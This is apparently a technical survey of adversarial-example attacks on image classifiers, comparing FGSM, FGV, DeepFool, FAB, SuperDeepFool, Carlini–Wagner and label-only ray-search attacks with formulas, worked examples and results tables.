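Rozsa and colleagues count both the FGSM and the FGV image for GoogLeNet as failures because their PASS is too low, even though the network mislabels them. FGV had to change one value by 120 steps, almost half the brightness range. In the hot/cold image, a perturbation with about one-seventh of FGV's L2 size was enough, so the gradient was a poor direction for this photograph.

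The paper does not state the threshold. The FGSM image for ResNet-152 passed at 0.917, so if the threshold was the same for both networks, it was above 0.663 and no higher than 0.917. The ResNet-152 image would also have failed under the 0.95 threshold that the group used for faces.

### Training on the altered images

To compare the methods as sources of training data, Rozsa and colleagues fine-tuned each of the three LeNets three times on each type of image, for 20,000 iterations after the original 10,000. They then tested the networks on the 10,000 standard MNIST test digits and on 70,000 altered digits kept out of training.

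| Extra training images | Error on MNIST | Error on altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (base network) | 0.937% | 64.21% |
| FGSM | 0.790% | 31.06% |
| FGV | 0.697% | 29.61% |
| One million randomly distorted digits | 0.697% | 48.35% |
| Hot/cold, nine classes | 0.683% | 21.10% |
| Hot/cold, nine classes, extended by 5% | 0.673% | 14.85% |

The paper calls the improvement of FGV over FGSM significant, but the error rates of 0.697% and 0.790% differ by about 9 wrong digits out of 10,000. This gap is smaller than the reported spread of ±0.122 percentage points between FGSM training runs. Training on 37,663 FGV images did match the result of training on a million randomly distorted digits.

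The table has no network trained for another 20,000 iterations on ordinary digits alone, so longer training may account for some of the improvement over the base network. The second test also favours hot/cold training, because 11 of its 14 types of altered digit are hot/cold images made without the sign function. The base network's error on this test is below 100% because the altered digits come from all three networks, and an image that fools one network may not fool another.

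Images with somewhat more distortion were better for training than the least distorted ones. In a separate test, Rozsa and colleagues grouped the training images by PASS. Images with a PASS between 0.8 and 0.9 gave the lowest error on ordinary digits, 0.82%, compared with 1.14% for those above 0.9. On altered digits, the errors were 8.13% and 13.90%, respectively. An attacker and someone who wants training data may therefore prefer different images.

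### Ten thousand photographs and eight networks

In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa and colleagues repeat the comparison on a larger scale. They attack 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, with FGSM, FGV and the hot/cold method aimed at the most similar class. They test eight networks: AlexNet, two VGG networks, two versions of GoogLeNet and three ResNets. All eight classify every photograph correctly before the attack.

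All three methods had high success rates on every network. FGV and hot/cold perturbations had significantly larger L-infinity norms than FGSM perturbations, but their PASS scores were comparable or higher. As with the digits, the averages appear only in plots.

Because pixel values must stay whole numbers, the L2 size of an FGSM perturbation can hardly fall below about 388, whatever its direction. FGV perturbations can be smaller. For the tiger shark, the FGV perturbation has an L2 size of 60.93 on GoogLeNet, 111.43 on ResNet-50 and 165.93 on ResNet-152.

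PASS is much less sensitive at this scale. A perturbation of ±1 on a perfectly flat patch gives an SSIM of about 0.98, and the shark's FGV images all score above 0.998. When a step of 1 is enough to change the label, both methods score close to 1, which may be why the advantage in PASS is less consistent here than on the digits.

### Transfer between networks

Rozsa and colleagues then tested whether images made for one network fooled the other seven. FGSM images transferred best between networks of the same family:

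| Made for | Tested on | FGSM images that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 29.00% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 27.59% |
| GoogLeNet (Berkeley version) | GoogLeNet (Princeton version) | 14.23% |
| GoogLeNet (Princeton version) | GoogLeNet (Berkeley version) | 12.88% |
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 12.13% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | 7.97% |

FGV and hot/cold images transferred much less often. The highest rate for any pair of networks was 9.99%, for hot/cold images made for ResNet-152 and tested on AlexNet. Images made for AlexNet almost never fooled another network.

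Rozsa and colleagues attribute the difference to the sign function. The sign function causes FGSM to make unnecessarily large changes to pixels that matter little to the network under attack, and they believe these changes help the image fool other networks. A plausible reason is that another network relies on some of those pixels. FGV concentrates its changes on the pixels that matter to the first network.

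The experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of size. Each image uses the shortest successful step along its direction, so FGSM and FGV images differ in L2 size as well as direction, and larger perturbations tend to transfer better. Rozsa and colleagues also use larger perturbations to explain why images made for the ResNets transferred more widely than others. A comparison at equal L2 size would have shown whether direction matters by itself.

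They conclude that transfer poses a moderate security threat at most. But their images are only just past the decision boundary of the network they were made for, which leaves little margin for fooling a different one. An attacker who cares more about transfer than visibility can take a longer step. The rates also include some images with highly visible noise, because they set no PASS threshold.

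### Accuracy and robustness

The same study finds that more accurate networks are harder to fool. The perturbations generally grow in both L2 and L-infinity size, and PASS falls, from AlexNet, which mislabels 43% of ImageNet validation images, to ResNet-152, which mislabels 25%. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks learn features that separate the classes better.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, reach the opposite conclusion from 18 ImageNet networks. They used two stronger attacks, a repeated version of FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises for a small L2 perturbation. Both succeeded on nearly 100% of images. Among the six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the perturbation shrank as accuracy rose:

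L-infinity size = 0.029 · ln(classification error) + 0.062

The formula gives about 0.038 for AlexNet, which has a classification error of 43.1%, and 0.011 for NASNet, which has a classification error of 17.3%. It does not fit all 18 networks. For example, one of the small MobileNets was among the least accurate and also among the easiest to fool. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size.

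Su and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this question because a one-step attack overstates the distance to a wrong label whenever the gradient is a poor direction, as on the GoogLeNet goldfish. If this happens more often on accurate networks, those networks will look more robust than they are. The studies also used different targets. Rozsa and colleagues accepted any wrong label, while Su and colleagues based their formula on attacks towards a random class.

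The two results partly agree. Su and colleagues found that deeper versions of the same architecture needed slightly larger L-infinity perturbations, which fits the tiger shark figures for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152.

### Facial attributes

In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016), Rozsa, Günther and colleagues applied a raw-gradient step to networks that detect attributes such as a beard or a smile. They trained a separate network for each of 40 attributes in CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face photographs. Each network outputs a single score f(x), and a positive score means the attribute is present.

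Their attack, the fast flipping attribute method (FFA), moves the image along the gradient of f to push the score towards zero and past it, with the same line search as in FGV. The networks' training loss is (f − y)², where the label y is 1 or −1. Its gradient is 2(f − y)∇f, so FFA follows the same line through image space as FGV.

However, the two can point in opposite directions along that line. If the score is 1.2 and the label is 1, raising the loss pushes the score further from zero. FGSM has the same problem because it also follows the loss, while FFA always moves the score towards zero. This gives FFA an advantage unrelated to the sign function.

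In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) used 1,000 photographs to measure how many correct classifications each attack reversed at different PASS thresholds. They trained a second set of networks with cross-entropy, where a higher loss always favours the wrong answer.

| Minimum PASS | FGSM, squared loss | FFA, squared loss | FGSM, cross-entropy | FFA, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
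| None | 41.8% | 47.2% | 58.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.90 | 26.5% | 38.1% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| 0.95 | 23.0% | 36.6% | 32.5% | 57.2% |
| 0.99 | 11.1% | 30.0% | 12.7% | 43.9% |

FFA's lead over FGSM grows as the PASS threshold rises, for both types of network. With the squared loss, 64% of FFA's successful images have a PASS of at least 0.99, compared with 27% of FGSM's. This is the clearest numerical evidence that raw-gradient steps give higher PASS scores than sign steps. With cross-entropy, however, FFA lowers only the higher of two logits and no longer matches FGV exactly.

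The study's main threshold is 0.95, which Rozsa and colleagues took from work by Flynn and colleagues (2013) on SSIM and just noticeable differences. Rozsa and colleagues did not check the threshold with people looking at these faces.

Both attacks improved when they took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. On the cross-entropy networks, repeated FGSM reversed 88.5% of classifications and repeated FFA reversed 80.5% when visibility was ignored. At a PASS of 0.95 or more, FFA reversed 78.4% and FGSM 67.5%. The comparison favours FFA somewhat because FFA could use fractional pixel values between steps, while FGSM had to use whole ones.

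The face study also weakens the group's earlier claim about accuracy. A single network that predicts all 40 attributes had an average error of 9.06%, slightly lower than the separate networks' 9.20%. But repeated FFA reversed 73.8% of its correct classifications at the 0.95 threshold, compared with 59.7% for the separate networks. Rozsa and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are "not necessarily correlated".

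### Tests on newer networks

The networks in these FGV and FFA comparisons all date from 2016 or earlier. No one appears to have published a test of FGV, under that name, on current classifiers, so the size of its advantage in PASS on newer architectures is unknown.

The raw-gradient step is still used as the L2 version of the fast gradient method. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes this method as weak by modern standards, because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image, but still highly effective against models without robust training.

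## Searches that follow the decision boundary

FGV computes the gradient once, at the original image, and averages over all the wrong classes. DeepFool, a 2015 attack, handles each wrong class separately and recomputes the gradients after every step. It estimates the distance to a decision boundary with a formula that is exact for a linear classifier.

### The distance to a linear boundary

Suppose every logit is a linear function of the pixels. Let G = z_y − z_k be the gap between the logits of the current class y and a wrong class k, and let w = ∇z_k − ∇z_y be the difference between their gradients. A perturbation δ narrows the gap by w · δ, so it reaches the boundary between the two classes when w · δ = G.

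As with the FGV step, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the smallest L2 size that can do this:

G / ‖w‖₂

Only one perturbation is that short:

δ = (G / ‖w‖₂²) · w

The boundary is flat and perpendicular to w, so the smallest L2 perturbation moves the image parallel to w until it reaches the boundary. The perturbation's length is the logit gap divided by the norm of the gradient difference.

When there are several wrong classes, the nearest boundary belongs to the class with the smallest G/‖w‖₂, which may not be the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose class A's logit is 3 below the current class's and its gradient difference has norm 5, while class B's logit is 2 below and its gradient difference has norm 2. The boundary with A is 3/5 = 0.6 away, and the boundary with B is 2/2 = 1.0 away. A is nearer despite its lower logit because its gap closes faster as the image changes.

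The step to A is 3/25 = 0.12 times w. As in FGV, each pixel changes in proportion to a raw gradient, but the gradient is of a logit difference instead of the loss. Huang and colleagues' class-by-class step follows the same rule but uses probabilities instead of logits.

Under the L-infinity norm, the distance is G/‖w‖₁, and the shortest step moves every pixel by that amount in the direction given by the sign of its entry in w.

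### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply this formula to neural networks by treating the network as linear around the current image. The search repeats four operations:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. Divide each wrong class's logit gap by the norm of its gradient difference.
3. Take the perpendicular step to the boundary of the class with the smallest result.
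4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise start again from the new image.

In the example with classes A and B, a linear classifier would reach a tie after the first step of 0.6. In a real network, the current class's score might still be higher by 0.5 at that point. If the gradient difference there has a norm of 4, the next step has a length of 0.5/4 = 0.125. With two classes, repeating these steps is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, which usually converges quickly. In the paper's tests, DeepFool needed fewer than three steps.

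DeepFool's steps can converge on the decision boundary, where the two classes have equal scores and the label has not yet changed. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 at the end.

Each step of DeepFool requires a gradient for every class considered, which would be 1,000 for ImageNet. The implementation in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* lets the user test fewer classes. The report lists DeepFool as untargeted only, since the search goes to whichever boundary is nearest.

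Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues. The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's L2 norm.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Szegedy and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Fully connected network (MNIST) | 11% | 39% | 12% |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 2.3% | 12% | 2.4% |
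| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 3.0% | 13% | 3.9% |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.27% | 3.5% | not tested |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.19% | 4.7% | not tested |

DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than the optimisation attack and computed them much faster. For LeNet on MNIST, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, compared with more than 4 seconds for the optimisation attack.

The DeepFool paper's comparison with FGSM exaggerates DeepFool's advantage. DeepFool adapts its step length to each image, but for FGSM the paper used a single ε for all images on each network, the smallest that made the network mislabel 90% of them. Most images would have changed label at a smaller ε, which a separate line search for each image, like the one Rozsa and colleagues used, would have found. Under the L-infinity norm, where FGSM should do best, the sign version of DeepFool still needed perturbations only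 about a third to a half as large as FGSM's.

An inaccurate attack can also mislead researchers about how well a defence works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the Network in Network model further on FGSM images and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first pass through the data.

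### Why DeepFool misses the closest point

DeepFool's final image lies close to the decision boundary, but another point on the boundary may be closer to the original image, because each step takes the shortest path to the boundary from the current image rather than from the original. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the search as greedy and do not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation.

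In a two-pixel example, the coordinates are the changes to each pixel, so the original image is at (0, 0). DeepFool's first step raises the first pixel by 3. At (3, 0) the gradient has turned to point along (0.6, 0.8), and the boundary is another 2 away in that direction. The second step adds (1.2, 1.6) and moves the image to (4.2, 1.6), which is 4.49 from the original. If the boundary is straight in this region, its closest point to the original is (2.28, 3.04), at a distance of 3.8. DeepFool's perturbation is therefore 18% longer than necessary, and scaling it down would not help because it already ends exactly on the boundary.

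The smallest perturbation ends on the decision boundary, so any shortening restores the correct label, and it is perpendicular to the boundary at that point. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested whether DeepFool's perturbations have both properties on CIFAR-10. They scaled down the perturbations of 1,000 images for a ResNet-18, and the share of images that still fooled the network fell sharply only when the perturbations had shrunk to about 90% of their original length. This means DeepFool often went past the boundary by about a tenth of the perturbation's length.

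The perturbation's direction was further off. A perturbation perpendicular to the boundary would make an angle with a cosine of 1 with the gradient at the final image. The average cosine was 0.89 for a small LeNet but only 0.14 for the ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, a larger residual network. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, so on the ResNet-18 the perturbation ran almost parallel to the boundary.

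### FAB

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keep DeepFool's linear approximation but pull the search back towards the original. At each step their attack, FAB, finds the closest point on the linearised boundary to the current image, as DeepFool does, and also the closest point to the original. The next image is a weighted average of the two:

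next image = (1 − α) · (closest point to the current image) + α · (closest point to the original)

The weight α is the current image's distance from the linearised boundary divided by the sum of that distance and the original image's distance from it, up to a fixed maximum. In the two-pixel example, the distances at (3, 0) are 2 for the current image and 3.8 for the original, so α would be 2/5.8, or about 0.34. But the maximum for small images is 0.1, which gives an image at about (4.01, 1.74). This image is 4.37 from the original, compared with 4.49 for DeepFool. FAB limits the weight because the linear approximation comes from the current image and may be wrong further away. It also lengthens each step slightly, by 5% on small images, to cross the boundary sooner.

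One such step gains little, but FAB continues after the label changes, whereas DeepFool stops. Whenever FAB finds a mislabelled image, it moves 10% of the way back to the original and resumes the search from there. Over 100 or more iterations, it follows the boundary towards points closer to the original and keeps the closest mislabelled image it finds. A short search along the line from that image to the original then removes any remaining overshoot. The user can also restart the search from random points near the original.

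FAB also accounts for the limits on pixel values when it computes its step, whereas DeepFool ignores them and clips the result afterward. Suppose the gradient difference for a two-pixel image is (3, 4) and the gap is 50. DeepFool's perpendicular step is (6, 8). If the second pixel is already at 250, it can rise by only 5, so clipping leaves (6, 5), which closes 38 of the 50. FAB solves for the smallest step that closes the whole gap within the pixel limits, which is (10, 5). This calculation takes about as long as sorting the pixel values, which is little compared with the time needed to compute the gradients.

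The mean L2 sizes show how much these changes matter on different networks, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network | DeepFool | FAB |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, adversarial training under L-infinity | 4.95 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, adversarial training under L2 | 3.10 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training under L-infinity | 0.96 | 0.73 |
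| CIFAR-10, adversarial training under L2 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

On the ordinary MNIST network, DeepFool's perturbations were only 13% larger than FAB's. On the MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks, they were more than four times as large, so a tester using DeepFool alone would have greatly overestimated that network's robustness to L2 perturbations.

FAB and DeepFool also avoid the rounding that can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 can cause this rounding, but it doesn't change the distance G/‖w‖₂ because the gap and the gradient grow by the same factor. Croce and Hein show the difference on a published CIFAR-10 defence with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 90.2%. After they divided the logits by a million, PGD with a well-chosen step size reduced accuracy to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without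 any rescaling.

PGD was a stronger attack than FAB on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, where it left slightly lower average accuracy under the L2 and L-infinity norms. Standard FAB also needs the gradients of all classes at every iteration, so for datasets with 1,000 classes Croce and Hein offer a version that approaches the boundary of one high-scoring wrong class at a time.

### Approaching from the far side

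DeepFool and FAB start at the original image, where a defended network's gradient may be a poor guide to the boundary. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack, starts from a different image that the network already assigns to another class. In the paper's experiments, this is the closest image in the dataset with a different predicted label. A binary search between this image and the original finds a point on the boundary, and the attack then follows the boundary towards the original.

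Each step s from the current image x̃ solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖x − (x̃ + s)‖ₚ subject to 0 ≤ x̃ + s ≤ 1, b · s = c and ‖s‖₂² ≤ r

Here x is the original image, and b is the gradient of the gap between the correct class and the best wrong class. c is the change that would put the new image on the linearised boundary, and r keeps the step small enough for the linear approximation to be reasonable. The attack moves as close to the original as it can while staying on the boundary and within the valid pixel range. It can minimise the L0, L1, L2 or L-infinity size of the perturbation, depending on p.

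Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most reliable near the boundary, and their results fit this. On an ordinary ResNet-50, their attack's perturbations had a median L2 size of 0.13, barely below the 0.14 of the Carlini–Wagner attack. On an MNIST network with adversarial training, the median was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner. They tried many settings for each rival attack, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the difference.

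The 1.15 is close to FAB's 1.12 on an MNIST network that Mądry's group also trained against L-infinity attacks, even though the two searches start from opposite sides of the boundary. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a median and the other a mean, and the test images differ, but both distances are far below DeepFool's 4.95.

### Boundary Projection

In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) split the search into two stages. Their attack, Boundary Projection, first takes steps of increasing length along the loss gradient until the label changes, without trying to find the closest point. On ImageNet, this stage used about 3 of the 20 gradients allowed for each image. The attack uses the remaining gradients to shorten the perturbation.

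When the current image has a wrong label, the attack moves it at right angles to the loss gradient. In the linear approximation, this leaves the loss unchanged, so the image should keep its wrong label while it gets closer to the original. Each move shortens the perturbation by a set fraction, which decreases during the search. In the two-pixel example, a 10% reduction moves the image along the boundary from (4.2, 1.6) to about (3.39, 2.21), and further moves bring it closer to (2.28, 3.04). If the image returns to the correct class, the attack steps along the gradient to leave it again.

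Zhang and colleagues also require whole-number pixel values, as Rozsa and colleagues did for FGV. Rounding has a large effect because many of the computed changes are smaller than one 8-bit step. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations on ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| When the attack rounds | 20 gradients | 100 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
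| After every step | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| After every step, with step lengths adjusted for rounding | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Rounding after every step lets later steps compensate for the rounding error. If the attack rounds only at the end, it can't correct the error, and 80 more gradients bring almost no improvement. An L2 size of 0.28 equals about 71 on the 0 to 255 scale. Every changed value must move by at least 1 on that scale, so at most about 5,100 values can differ from the original.

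With the same rounding requirement, FGSM's perturbations had an average L2 size of 9.18 on ImageNet and fooled the network on only 88% of images. DDN, an attack that lengthens or shortens the perturbation after each step, averaged 1.18 with 20 gradients and 0.43 with 100. On CIFAR-10 with 100 gradients, Boundary Projection lost its advantage. It averaged 0.30 and fooled the network on 97% of images, while DDN averaged 0.21 and fooled it every time.

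### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool corrects the direction of DeepFool's perturbation with one extra operation. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient difference w at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation δ that lies along w:

new δ = (δ · w / ‖w‖₂²) · w

In the two-pixel example, this moves the image from (4.2, 1.6) directly to (2.28, 3.04), the closest point on the boundary. If the boundary were curved, the new image would usually land short of it or beyond it. If the label is correct again, SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool from the new image and projects again. It stops once a projected image has a wrong label. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that this took no more than about five or six rounds.

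They also tried other mixtures of the two operations. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool alone produced perturbations with a median L2 size of 0.15. Alternating one DeepFool step with one projection reduced this to 0.13, and running DeepFool to the boundary before each projection reduced it to 0.10. Following one DeepFool step with three projections was less effective, at 0.14. They speculate that repeated projections undo some of the progress towards the boundary.

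The projection brings the perturbation much closer to perpendicular to the decision boundary. The average cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular rises from 0.14 to 0.72 on the ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 on WRN-28-10. These values are still below 1, so many of the perturbations are probably not the smallest possible.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the attacks on several networks. Each cell gives the median L2 size, followed by the average number of gradient computations per image.

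| Network | DeepFool | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 0.26 (14) | 0.11 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.31 (23) | 0.10 (900) | 0.09 (37) |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 1.36 (34) | 0.81 (900) | 0.80 (49) |
| Robustly trained network (MNIST) | 5.31 (43) | 3.34 (10,000) | 1.37 (52) |

On both ImageNet networks, FAB and SuperDeepFool found perturbations of almost the same size, and SuperDeepFool's main advantage was speed. Their perturbation sizes differed more on the MNIST network, but SuperDeepFool still had not found the minimum there, since another attack, ALMA, reached a smaller median of 1.26 with 1,000 gradients.

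SuperDeepFool's standard form is untargeted and uses the L2 norm. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe simple changes that adapt it to targeted attacks and to the L-infinity norm, but they leave full testing to later work.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't compute a gradient or a logit gap. Far from the boundary, small changes to the image don't change the label, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Near the boundary, small changes can flip the label, so the attacker can work out the boundary's direction by querying many points and seeing which side each is on.

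The Boundary Attack, published in 2018, starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels, such as random noise or a photograph from another class. It combines small random moves along the boundary with moves towards the original image, and keeps those that leave the label wrong. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the large number of queries it needs to this random sampling, which makes little use of the classifier's earlier answers.

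HopSkipJump, from 2020, uses queries to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It adds many small random vectors separately to an image on the boundary and queries the label of each result. It then sums the vectors that gave a wrong label and subtracts those that gave the correct one. The parts of the vectors that run along the boundary tend to cancel, while the parts that point across it add up. The attack steps in the resulting direction, into the region of wrong labels, then uses a binary search towards the original image to find a new boundary point, which is usually closer to the original.

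### Ray search

Ray search treats the problem as a choice of direction. For a direction θ from the original image x, let g(θ) be the distance at which the label first changes:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λ · θ/‖θ‖ has a wrong label

The attacker looks for the direction θ with the smallest g(θ), the distance to the decision boundary along θ. FGV's line search estimates this distance for one fixed direction. The predicted label changes abruptly, but g usually varies smoothly with θ, so the attacker can improve the direction by gradient descent on g.

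Each value of g requires a binary search, which might take ten queries. OPT, a ray search from 2019, estimates the gradient of g by changing θ slightly in many random directions and measuring g each time. With 200 random directions, one gradient estimate would take about 2,000 queries.

Sign-OPT, from 2020, replaces each of these binary searches with a single query. The attacker moves the distance g(θ) along the slightly changed direction and checks the label. The boundary is further away in that direction if the label is still correct, and nearer if it is wrong. The estimate adds up the random directions, each with a plus or minus sign based on its label check, so 200 directions require about 200 queries.

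Like FGSM, Sign-OPT keeps the signs and discards the magnitudes. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, calculate the resulting loss of accuracy for random directions at right angles to each other. For q directions in an image with d values, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

√(2q / (πd))

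Including the magnitudes would raise the cosine by a factor of 1.25, to about √(q/d). The same factor separates FGSM from FGV for Gaussian gradients. For a realistic image with 150,528 values, 200 directions give an expected cosine of only 0.029 for the sign estimate and 0.036 for the full estimate. Using only the signs therefore loses some accuracy but needs about a tenth of the queries. Doubling the cosine requires four times as many directions.

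### The 2025 ray searches

Ma and colleagues report that earlier ray searches were no more query-efficient than methods such as HopSkipJump. They improve the gradient estimate with a surrogate, a different classifier to which the attacker has white-box access. The attacker finds where the ray crosses the surrogate's boundary and computes the gradient of the surrogate's logit gap there with respect to the ray direction θ. Ma and colleagues prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's distance function. The attacker uses it as an informed guess alongside the random directions.

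The paper offers two ways to use the surrogate's gradient as a guess. Prior-Sign-OPT treats it like any other direction and keeps only the sign of the directional derivative along it. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, far better than a typical random direction. By the paper's formula, combining it with 199 random directions gives an expected cosine of only about 0.036. This is worse than using the surrogate's gradient alone, because keeping only signs gives it no more weight than any random direction.

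Prior-OPT measures how fast g changes along the surrogate's gradient and along the combined random direction, and weights the two accordingly. In the same example, this gives a cosine of about 0.104 with a few additional binary searches. If the surrogate's gradient is misleading, its measured slope is small, so the method gives more weight to the random directions. It can also combine several surrogates.

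ARS-OPT, an attack by Xu and colleagues, keeps a running record of past updates, called momentum, alongside the current direction. It estimates the gradient at a mixture of the two, which approximates where the search is heading, and then updates both. A version called PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients. Xu and colleagues prove that after T iterations the expected gap from the best possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with 1/T for ordinary gradient descent. Guarantees of this kind generally require a convex function, but the distance to a neural network's decision boundary need not be convex.

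In tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues report that their attack is more query-efficient than 11 earlier methods, and Xu and colleagues report that theirs is more efficient than 13. Xu and colleagues also attacked a classifier based on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. The two papers share four authors, so the second is not an independent check of the first.

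## Searches that trade perturbation size against misclassification

DeepFool and its successors estimate where the decision boundary lies and step towards it. An older family of attacks gives the whole minimum-norm problem to a general-purpose optimiser. An optimiser that follows gradients can't work with the condition that the label must be wrong, because the label stays the same almost everywhere and then jumps. These attacks replace the condition with an extra term in the quantity to minimise:

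minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Here f is a misclassification loss, which is high while the classifier gives the correct label and falls as the image gets closer to being misclassified. The constant c sets the weight of this loss relative to the size of the perturbation. This is a penalty method. Most of its computation goes into finding a good c, and later attacks are mainly designed to avoid that search.

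### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a penalty method for the first attack on deep image classifiers. The attacker picks a target label t and solves

minimise c · ‖δ‖ + J(θ, x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

where J is the training loss for t. The optimiser, L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients, and the box-constrained version keeps every variable within set limits.

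In this formula, c multiplies the size of the perturbation, not the loss, so a larger c gives a smaller perturbation. The attacker solves the problem for several values of c. The paper describes this as a search for the minimum c that produces the label t, but the smallest perturbation should come from the largest c that still produces that label.

The method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation. Szegedy and colleagues still found a hardly visible perturbation for every image they tried. On MNIST, they needed an average root-mean-square change of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make a small network mislabel every digit. For a digit with 784 pixels, this is an L2 size of about 1.8. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still labeled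 correctly.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a stronger penalty attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the probabilities produced by an earlier copy of it. Earlier work had reported that this defence cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image. Its L2 version solves

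minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The loss f is a margin between logits:

f(x′) = max(highest logit of any class other than t − logit of t, 0)

For the photograph with logits of 9 for goldfish, 7 for starfish and 5 for turtle, f is 9 − 5 = 4 if the target is turtle. It reaches 0 once the turtle logit equals the highest of the others. While f is 0, only the size term matters, so the optimiser shrinks the perturbation until f rises again.

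Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on MNIST. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, gave perturbations about 25% larger on average. Three other losses computed from probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of attempts. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to probabilities changing very little near the original image and steeply near the boundary. For one such loss, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial image. A constant large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore far too large near the boundary.

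The logit margin also explains the result on distilled networks. Distillation made the logits about 80 times larger, enough for rounding to reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The margin avoids this because it does not use the probabilities.

To keep pixel values valid, the attack optimises a new variable w instead of δ:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 for any w. A pixel at 0.9 starts with w at about 1.10. Raising w by 1 moves the pixel to about 0.985, and no further increase can push it past 1. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so the implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) first multiplies the rescaled values by a constant.

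The change of variable matters less than the choice of loss. Clipping the pixel values after each step gave an average perturbation size of 3.41 in the same MNIST test, compared with 3.47 for the tanh version.

The attacker chooses c by binary search, running the optimiser with one value, then trying a larger one if the label has not changed and a smaller one if it has. The attacker keeps the smallest successful perturbation from any round. In their tests of the different losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each. They found that the smallest c that works is usually a good choice. For 70% of images, it gave a perturbation within 5% of the best found with any c, and for 98%, within 30%.

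The attack allows fractional pixel values and rounds them to whole numbers at the end. If rounding restores the correct label, a further search changes one pixel value at a time until the model misclassifies the image again.

The L-infinity version needs a different size term because the gradient of the L-infinity norm affects only the largest change. The optimiser can shrink the change to one pixel while the change to another grows, then do the reverse. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change by the amount it exceeds a threshold, and they lower the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fit under it.

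### The confidence margin

An image from this search ends almost exactly on the decision boundary. To make an image that the classifier mislabels more firmly, the attacker replaces the 0 in the loss with −κ:

f(x′) = max(highest logit of any class other than t − logit of t, −κ)

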